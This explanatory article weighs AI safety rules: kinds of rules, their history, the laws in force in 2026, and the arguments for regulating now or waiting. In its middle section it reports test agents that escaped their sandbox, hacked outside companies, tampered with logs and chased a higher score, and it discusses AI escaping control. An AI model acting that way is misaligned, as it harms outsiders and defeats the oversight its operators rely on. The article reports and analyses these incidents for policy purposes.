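# Does AI need safety rules now, and who should write them?

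## What the debate is about and how it began

AI safety rules are written norms for building, testing and releasing artificial intelligence so that it does not do serious harm. They range from unenforced one-page lists of principles to laws that let a regulator fine a company several per cent of its worldwide sales. People use "rule" and "guideline" loosely for that whole range, but a binding rule is one that the law backs with a penalty. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that make them. These companies, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

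The debate is about when to write safety rules for AI and who should write them. Some people want rules now, while much of the evidence about the dangers is missing, and others want to wait until researchers understand the technology and its harms better. Companies, governments, researchers or some mixed body could write the rules. The questions of when and who are separate, but people often treat them as one, since many who want rules soon also want governments to write them, and many who would wait are content to let companies look after safety in the meantime.

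All three speakers at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026 agreed that AI needs more oversight, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He would let states keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. He complained that state laws require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal data needed to do so. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband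 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Both men accept that AI needs safety rules now. They disagree about who should write them, and specifically about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Fiefia objected even to a three-year preemption clause in a proposed federal bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### The ladder from principle to statute

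Written rules for AI come in about five forms, which can be ranked by how binding they are. The more binding a rule is, the harder it is for the people who must obey it to change it, and the worse the consequences of ignoring it. More binding rules are not necessarily stricter in content. For example, a company's own policy can require tests that no statute does.

The weakest rules are principles, which are short statements of aim, such as that competing developers should not cut corners on safety. Anyone can write them, and conferences, companies, churches and governments all have. A developer who ignores one faces nothing worse than some embarrassment, and the wording is usually so broad that a critic would struggle to show a breach.

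A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. For example, a company might commit to tighter security and stronger filters before it releases any model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Because companies write their own frameworks and can rewrite them, the main penalty for a broken promise is bad publicity. A legislature can add legal penalties and still leave the drafting to companies. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, and the state can seek fines from those that do not follow their own.

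A technical standard is a detailed specification that a committee agrees in a standards organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The committee members are largely experts sent by companies, with some academics and officials. A firm that ignores a standard may lose a certificate, or a customer who insisted on one, but it breaks no law. A standard carries legal weight when a law refers to it. In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft a standard. The EU then publishes the reference in its Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard", and regulators presume that a product conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to prove compliance itself.

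That arrangement gives private committees a surprising amount of influence over timing, given that they cannot penalise anyone. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an August 2025 one. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. By then the EU's legislators had postponed the high-risk part of the law, citing the missing standards as one reason.

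A code of practice explains how a firm can meet a duty that the law states only in general terms. The main example is the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, after rounds of comment from companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. Signing therefore gives a company guidance on what the regulator expects, but less legal protection than a standard would.

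The top level of rules is statute, which legislators write and regulators and courts enforce. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

American presidents have relied on executive orders to set AI policy. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it affects companies only through powers those agencies already have. The next president can quickly cancel it. Joe Biden signed a long order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

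### From the AAAI panel to Bletchley

AI researchers first took up both questions in an organised way in 2008, when their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The society's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes the members as leading AI researchers whom the president had brought together to think about the social side of machine intelligence. The panel's terms of reference, given in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, include the value of "formulating guidelines for guiding research" and of policies that would constrain what autonomous systems do.

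The panel met for three days at Asilomar in California, a site chosen to recall the 1975 conference there, where biologists had agreed limits on their own experiments with recombinant DNA. The panel agreed no such limits. Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that participants generally felt developments called for careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside the field, and the participants found them alarmist. The chairs reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines improve themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. Some members wanted to reassure the public. The profession's first position was therefore that rules were not needed yet, and it more or less assumed that it would write them itself. Five years later, by Selman's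 account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

Horvitz also started the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University, modeled on the AAAI panel. Its first report, published in September 2016, made a lasting objection to regulation. The study panel thought that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and is not one thing, and because its risks in a car differ from those in a hospital or a bank. This objection is different from saying that it is too early to regulate, since someone who accepts it will still reject a general AI law in ten years and may want strict rules for driverless cars today. The panel advised governments to acquire more technical expertise. A month later, the Obama White House published a similar report.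 Officials had asked for public comments, and they noted wide agreement among respondents that general rules for AI research and its uses would be "inadvisable at this time".

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, brought researchers, executives and philosophers back to Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid skimping on safety standards. Another is that AI systems capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning they can design and build their own more capable successors, should be subject to strict control measures. Thousands of people signed the principles, which were addressed largely to the people who had written them. Nobody was responsible for checking who followed them.

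That July, Elon Musk told the American state governors at their summer meeting that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and asked for regulation before it caused harm. He argued that regulators normally act after accidents and public outcry, which would be too late with AI. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would want regulations before people knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that the government's first job should be to learn what was going on in the field. Neither man suggested that anyone other than government should write the rules, so they disagreed only about timing, unlike Fiefia and Schruers, who disagreed about who should write them.

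Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, replied a week or so later that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible", since slowing AI down would also delay safer cars and better diagnosis. Musk said that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The exchange was widely reported but contained little argument. More usefully, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked what behaviour Musk's regulation was supposed to change, given that the dangerous systems did not exist, which was hard to answer in 2017. Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, suggested regulating what AI systems do but not AI research. He proposed some rules, including one that an AI system must disclose that it is not human.

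Meanwhile, companies, governments and other organisations were publishing principles for AI. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines for a 2019 survey and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued about 23% and government agencies about 21%. The guidelines converged on five themes: transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But no theme appeared in all 84, and the researchers found wide differences over what each one meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice, which are questions a rule would have to settle.

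The debate changed in 2023. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. About a week later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. No laboratory stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with prominent academics. The statement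 was short enough to attract them all partly because it did not propose any rules or specify who should write them.

Governments acted within months. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including internal and external testing before release. In November the British government gathered ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an institute to test models. Before the summit, it had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, which helped make it normal for developers to have a safety framework. By then Brooks's question also had at least the start of an answer, because there were particular models from particular companies,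 and a rule could require somebody to test them.

### What is in force in December 2026

The EU has the most extensive set of binding rules, though some are not yet in force. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, while the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software will not start until December 2027. The newest prohibition, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The United States has no comprehensive federal statute. The table lists only the main rules that bear on safety.

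| Jurisdiction | Rule | Author | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | European Parliament and Council | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Independent experts, at the Commission's invitation | Voluntary; one way to meet duties under the AI Act |
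| United States, federal | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | The president | Instructs agencies; developers may choose to submit models before release |
| United States, federal | White House Accord (September 2026) | The White House and six companies | Voluntary |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | State legislature | Binding since January 2026 |
| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | State legislature | Binding since January 2026 |
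| New York | RAISE Act | State legislature | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Testing agreements with the AI Security Institute | The institute and developers | Voluntary; no general AI statute |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Binding on services offered to the public |

The gap in the federal rows is deliberate policy. Vice President JD Vance has praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A few days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super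 Intelligence Force", whose members include Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials from this group met the signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

The administration has also tried to override state AI laws. So far it has used an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

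Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress after winning the midterm elections of 3 November, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That figure may overstate concern about AI safety, because the question combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose for reasons unrelated to model safety. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but thinks that strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

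The vote counts are less encouraging for its supporters. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) stressed in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. In National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), lawyers say that hearings and demands for documents will come first, in early 2027, and that comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach unless there is a major AI incident.

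Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The original bill would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in several areas. Trahan is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and they think the states may move faster than Congress anyway. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011.

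## The case for writing safety rules now

Many of the people now asking for AI safety rules build AI for a living. On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A day later, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

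The signatories want to be able to slow down later, but their statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's response also put the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future", as The Business Times reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The signatories do not all agree, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, signed mainly to make it common knowledge that coordination may become necessary, and he would like companies to start designing it before the government gets involved.

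Amodei went further in September, writing in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. Later that month, 22 researchers asked governments in a paper to prepare for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. These documents draw on four arguments, one of them much older than the present debate. Some of these arguments support passing a binding rule today, while others support only preparing for one by collecting information, drafting the rule and training people to enforce it.

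### Early control and late knowledge

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. At first, change is easy but nobody knows what to change, and by the time the harms are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Collingridge is quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). The later difficulty is largely political. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct control.

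Roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI, and a third of American wealth is in the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A strict rule that cut the value of those companies would now hurt many savers, who would have reason to oppose it. That was not true when the AAAI panel met in 2009.

Acting early also means acting in ignorance, so the dilemma does not by itself favour early rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the six-month pause requested in a 2023 open letter made little sense at the time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used the pause to learn how to prevent such behaviour. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that researchers can learn a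 great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

In Collingridge's terms, Amodei claims that people now know enough about AI to act and can still do so. If he is right, this is a good time to write rules. But the claim rests on his judgement of the technology, which Collingridge's argument cannot confirm. In 2023, someone relying on Collingridge alone could have supported the pause that Amodei thinks would have wasted time.

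The dilemma is more useful for choosing between kinds of rule. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A duty to report information meets that test, because legislators can repeal it easily and do not need to know which harms will occur before they impose it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) proposes several such duties for policymakers to consider. Companies would report what share of their research is done by AI systems, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Much of this information exists only inside the companies, and current reporting laws either do not properly cover internal use of AI or do not specify what to measure. Collingridge's argument therefore supports binding reporting rules now, but only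 preparation for stricter ones.

### The agents that left their tests

Some of the missing evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but Chan and colleagues report that they coordinated through a makeshift message board and reached the internet without authorisation. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information, and then tried to tamper with records of their activity. Axios names a second victim, the cloud computing company Modal Labs, and reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on the test.

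This shows that a leading developer could not keep its own agents inside a test, and that a model can harm outsiders before its release. Rules that take effect at release would have missed the problem, and so would the voluntary federal scheme for checking models before release.

The incident is weaker evidence that a new law would have prevented the break-in. American law already forbids breaking into other people's computers, and OpenAI had plenty of its own reasons to avoid attacking another company. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July attack is evidence about how such agents may behave, but it gives much less support to his timetable.

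Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on three real-world incidents during its own cybersecurity tests, and Amodei describes the company's incidents as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. This makes it harder to blame the July attack on one careless company and is an argument for giving every frontier developer the same duties. But outsiders cannot tell from three incidents how common the problem is, because they do not know how many tests Anthropic ran or what other developers have missed. Requiring developers to report incidents would help outsiders find out. Handing the tests to officials may not remove the risk, since Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

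The incidents mostly support rules about what happens inside companies. One suggestion in the September paper is that governments require developers to run certain tests on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to other networks. This would address the failure directly. A general limit on how fast models may improve needs a further argument, because even a slowly improving model can escape a badly built test.

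### Harms that cannot be undone

In 2017, Musk complained that regulators act only after accidents. His complaint is strongest when the first accident may be irreversible. After an air crash, by contrast, a regulator can still change the rules for other aircraft.

Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that this would help someone trying to start a pandemic more than those trying to stop it. A virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. The researchers also describe AI systems that keep running outside their operators' computers and become difficult to contain, and a company or state that turns a small lead in AI into power that nobody can check. The most extreme outcome they include is human extinction.

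Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that nobody knows for sure what will happen, that even the experts disagree, and that "cautious optimism" is the sensible course when so much is at stake. This argument doesn't depend on a catastrophe being likely, because even a modest chance of a very large and permanent loss can justify some expense now, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But Hassabis would begin with voluntary testing by a new standards body and make it compulsory only once the tests had proved effective.

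Delaying medical research can also do permanent harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. A rule that slows medical research by a year would leave other families in that position, and amending the rule later would not help them. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason against some safety rules as well as for others. It most clearly supports narrow rules that would slow ordinary medical research relatively little, such as a duty to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons.

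There must also be some reason to think the catastrophe could happen, or else anyone could justify any rule by imagining a bad enough outcome. The September paper tries to give such a reason for an intelligence explosion that would compress years of progress into months or less. It came out on 28 September, according to Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that was sceptical of the idea in 2009, is also an author. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

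The paper describes a feedback loop. AI systems doing research improve AI software, and better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers. Working against this, new ideas become harder to find as a field matures. The researchers express the balance in an equation for the growth of software quality, *A*:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*E* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and slows when *r* is below 1.

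An earlier study of three areas of AI research gave average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the doubling before it. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The calculation has large gaps, and Chan and colleagues describe most of them. It assumes full automation of AI research, which nobody has achieved, and it ignores possible shortages of computing power and data. The 90% range for *r* extends below 1 in two of the three areas. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimate of *r* too high. An intelligence explosion is therefore a serious possibility,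 but its odds are unknown.

The paper's recommendations seem suitably cautious. It suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting, and outside evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally. For stronger measures, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, it mostly recommends that governments develop the means to impose them. The risk of irreversible harm justifies a binding rule now when the danger is specific and the safeguard imposes little burden. A general limit on the pace of capability gains is harder to justify when the numbers behind it are so uncertain, though governments have good reason to find out how one would work.

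### Competition between developers

A developer that spends six months on safety while its rivals carry on may lose customers, investors and staff. The effort would also do little to make the world safer, because the rivals' models would still be on the market. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

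The table shows the dilemma for two companies, A and B. The numbers are invented. Each number reflects a company's profits and its share of the harm from any disaster, and higher is better for the company.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A expects B to be careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 5 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, it gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing, so it still races. B reasons the same way. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

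Now suppose a law fines any company 3 for racing. Racing against a careful rival then yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for being careful. Racing against a racing rival yields −2, which is less than the 0 for being careful. Each company now does better by being careful, whatever the other does, so the law gives both a result they wanted but could not reach separately.

The law works only if the regulator can detect racing. If it catches half of all violations, the average fine falls to 1.5, and racing against a careful rival is worth 3.5, again more than 3. This helps to explain why the first step in Amodei's plan is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He considers them key to verifying any promise to slow down. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the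 rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

Companies sometimes act carefully without a common rule. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also paused its own model training after the July attack. But letting in evaluators probably hurts a company much less than falling a year behind, and a company that has just lost control of its agents has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. These examples show that companies can sometimes resist the pressure to race, but not that one would accept a long slowdown alone.

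Amodei has also argued for years that companies can compete on safety. If customers and recruits prefer a careful developer, the numbers in the table change. A careful company facing a racing rival might get 2 instead of 0, more than the 1 it would get by racing. But it would still be tempted to race against a careful rival if doing so brought more than 3, so a reputation for safety has to be worth a lot to remove the dilemma entirely.

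In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and concludes that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A common speed limit could help the leading company keep its lead, which is a reason to be careful about who sets the limit. It does not refute the argument for having one, because the table is the same whichever company is ahead.

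Foreign competitors are a bigger difficulty, because an American law can change the incentives of two American companies and still leave a Chinese company free to race. Amodei responds, in comments quoted by ABC News, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares a possible international limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. But missiles are much easier to count than experiments inside a data centre, and Chan and colleagues ask for more research on how countries could verify each other's compliance.

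Of the four arguments, the competition argument most directly supports binding rules. A plan for a future rule does not change what either company gains by racing today. But the argument does little to show how careful the companies should be, since a weak rule that applied to everyone would also end the dilemma, though with less safety. It also does not require a legislature to make the rule, as long as someone can enforce it.

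### The slowness of law

Legislatures pass laws slowly, and the laws often take effect much later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Supporters of early rules conclude that legislators should start before the need is obvious.

Illinois's AI audit law, for example, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires audits from 2028, about 18 months later. One rough measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which that length doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. The table shows how much it would grow in 18 months at those two rates and at a rate in between,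 starting from a task that takes a person one working day.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Length of task at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 6-fold | 6 working days |
| 4 months | about 22-fold | about 22 working days |
| 3 months | 64-fold | 64 working days |

These trends may not continue. A shortage of data or computing power could slow progress, and automated research could speed it up. Nor is a system that can do tasks twice as long twice as dangerous. Still, even at the slowest rate, systems that could do a day's work when Illinois legislators passed the law would be able to do a week's work by the time of the first audits.

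An early start does not ensure that rules arrive on time, as the EU's late standards for high-risk AI show. The main sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California AI laws think AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. For that reason, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which they published on 3 September, asks the companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify. It calls the summer's incidents a warning shot and says the framework should not replace government action. Amodei similarly argues that, because laws take time, companies should voluntarily set standards together while legislators work (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He has since also proposed principles for a federal law.

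The slowness of law is therefore a reason to start legislating, but also a reason not to rely on legislation alone. Rules with fixed technical details may also be out of date by the time they apply. A legislature could address this by giving a regulator powers to use only when certain evidence appears, and by letting it revise the technical thresholds. Chan and colleagues recommend something similar, saying that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

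That kind of preparation still requires a binding law. If officials only do research and draft a bill, they will still have to get it through the legislature, the slowest step, when they have the least time. But a law passed in advance gives officials power over an industry before anyone knows exactly how they will need to use it. In the September paper's example of how that could go wrong, a government might slow down every company except the one it favours.

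## The case for waiting

People who want to delay safety rules for AI models have different reasons. A libertarian policy analyst, two Princeton computer scientists, the head of Meta and the president of the United States have all argued against early rules, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is and what would justify a new law. Few of them oppose all rules. Their arguments need separate answers, because evidence against one may not weaken another.

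### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, popularised the oldest of these arguments in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone first makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, society can deal with lesser problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer pressure, changing habits and, if necessary, narrow laws. The opposite approach is the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show that a product is safe before selling it.

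Thierer worries most about benefits that are lost without anyone noticing. People harmed by a dangerous product can complain that a regulator approved it, but people who would have benefited from a blocked product never find out, so officials have more reason to refuse than to approve. His standard example is the American internet of the 1990s. Companies could open a website without a licence, and Congress shielded them from liability for most of what their users posted. A regulator in 1995 could hardly have written sensible rules for businesses that did not exist yet.

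Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that a ban meant to stop AI from designing viruses could also deprive scientists of a quick way to develop vaccines. But the writer wants independent experts to test and approve the most powerful systems, which Thierer's default would not normally require.

Thierer's principle allows limits in advance where a harm is likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Someone who believes that AI could soon help a novice start a pandemic can therefore accept the principle and still want a binding safeguard. But the person asking for the rule has to supply the evidence, and much of it is inside the AI companies.

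Correcting harms as they appear also depends on noticing them and knowing who caused them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the fault to a product, and its maker's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Driverless cars went better under light regulation. Regulators mostly set standards and gathered evidence, but companies needed a licence, which regulators could revoke. They revoked Cruise's, and the company then fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

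### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for patience because they think technologies change society slowly. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect it to change a great deal. In a July 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still predicted that this would take "decades, not months or years".

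The case for waiting starts with a distinction between inventing AI methods, developing products with them, and people adopting those products. A better model does nothing for a hospital until somebody builds a medical tool with it, the hospital buys the tool and the staff change how they work. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs.

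Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most damage. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old methods. More complex tools can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of the inputs in its training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

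If AI is adopted slowly, and its benefits and risks come mainly from adoption, then institutions have time to adapt and the speed at which laboratories improve their models matters much less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge of advanced systems, since no sensible company would trust an AI with important decisions before it had done well at minor ones. They have more faith in restricting a model from outside (control), through measures such as limited access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, than in training it to behave as intended (alignment).

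They think safeguards inside a model are also a poor defence against criminals. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the model usually cannot tell which. A model that refused both would be useless to the marketer. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary enormously, and no record of similar events or reliable model supports them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It should prefer policies that help no matter who turns out to be right. They call their approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful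 AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They doubt that nonproliferation can work, because the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread widely. It would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so one stolen or faulty model could do a lot of harm.

Their list of policies that help in any case includes transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. These are binding safety rules, and some of them resemble the reporting duties that Chan and colleagues suggest. The two groups disagree more about whether governments should prepare to limit the models themselves.

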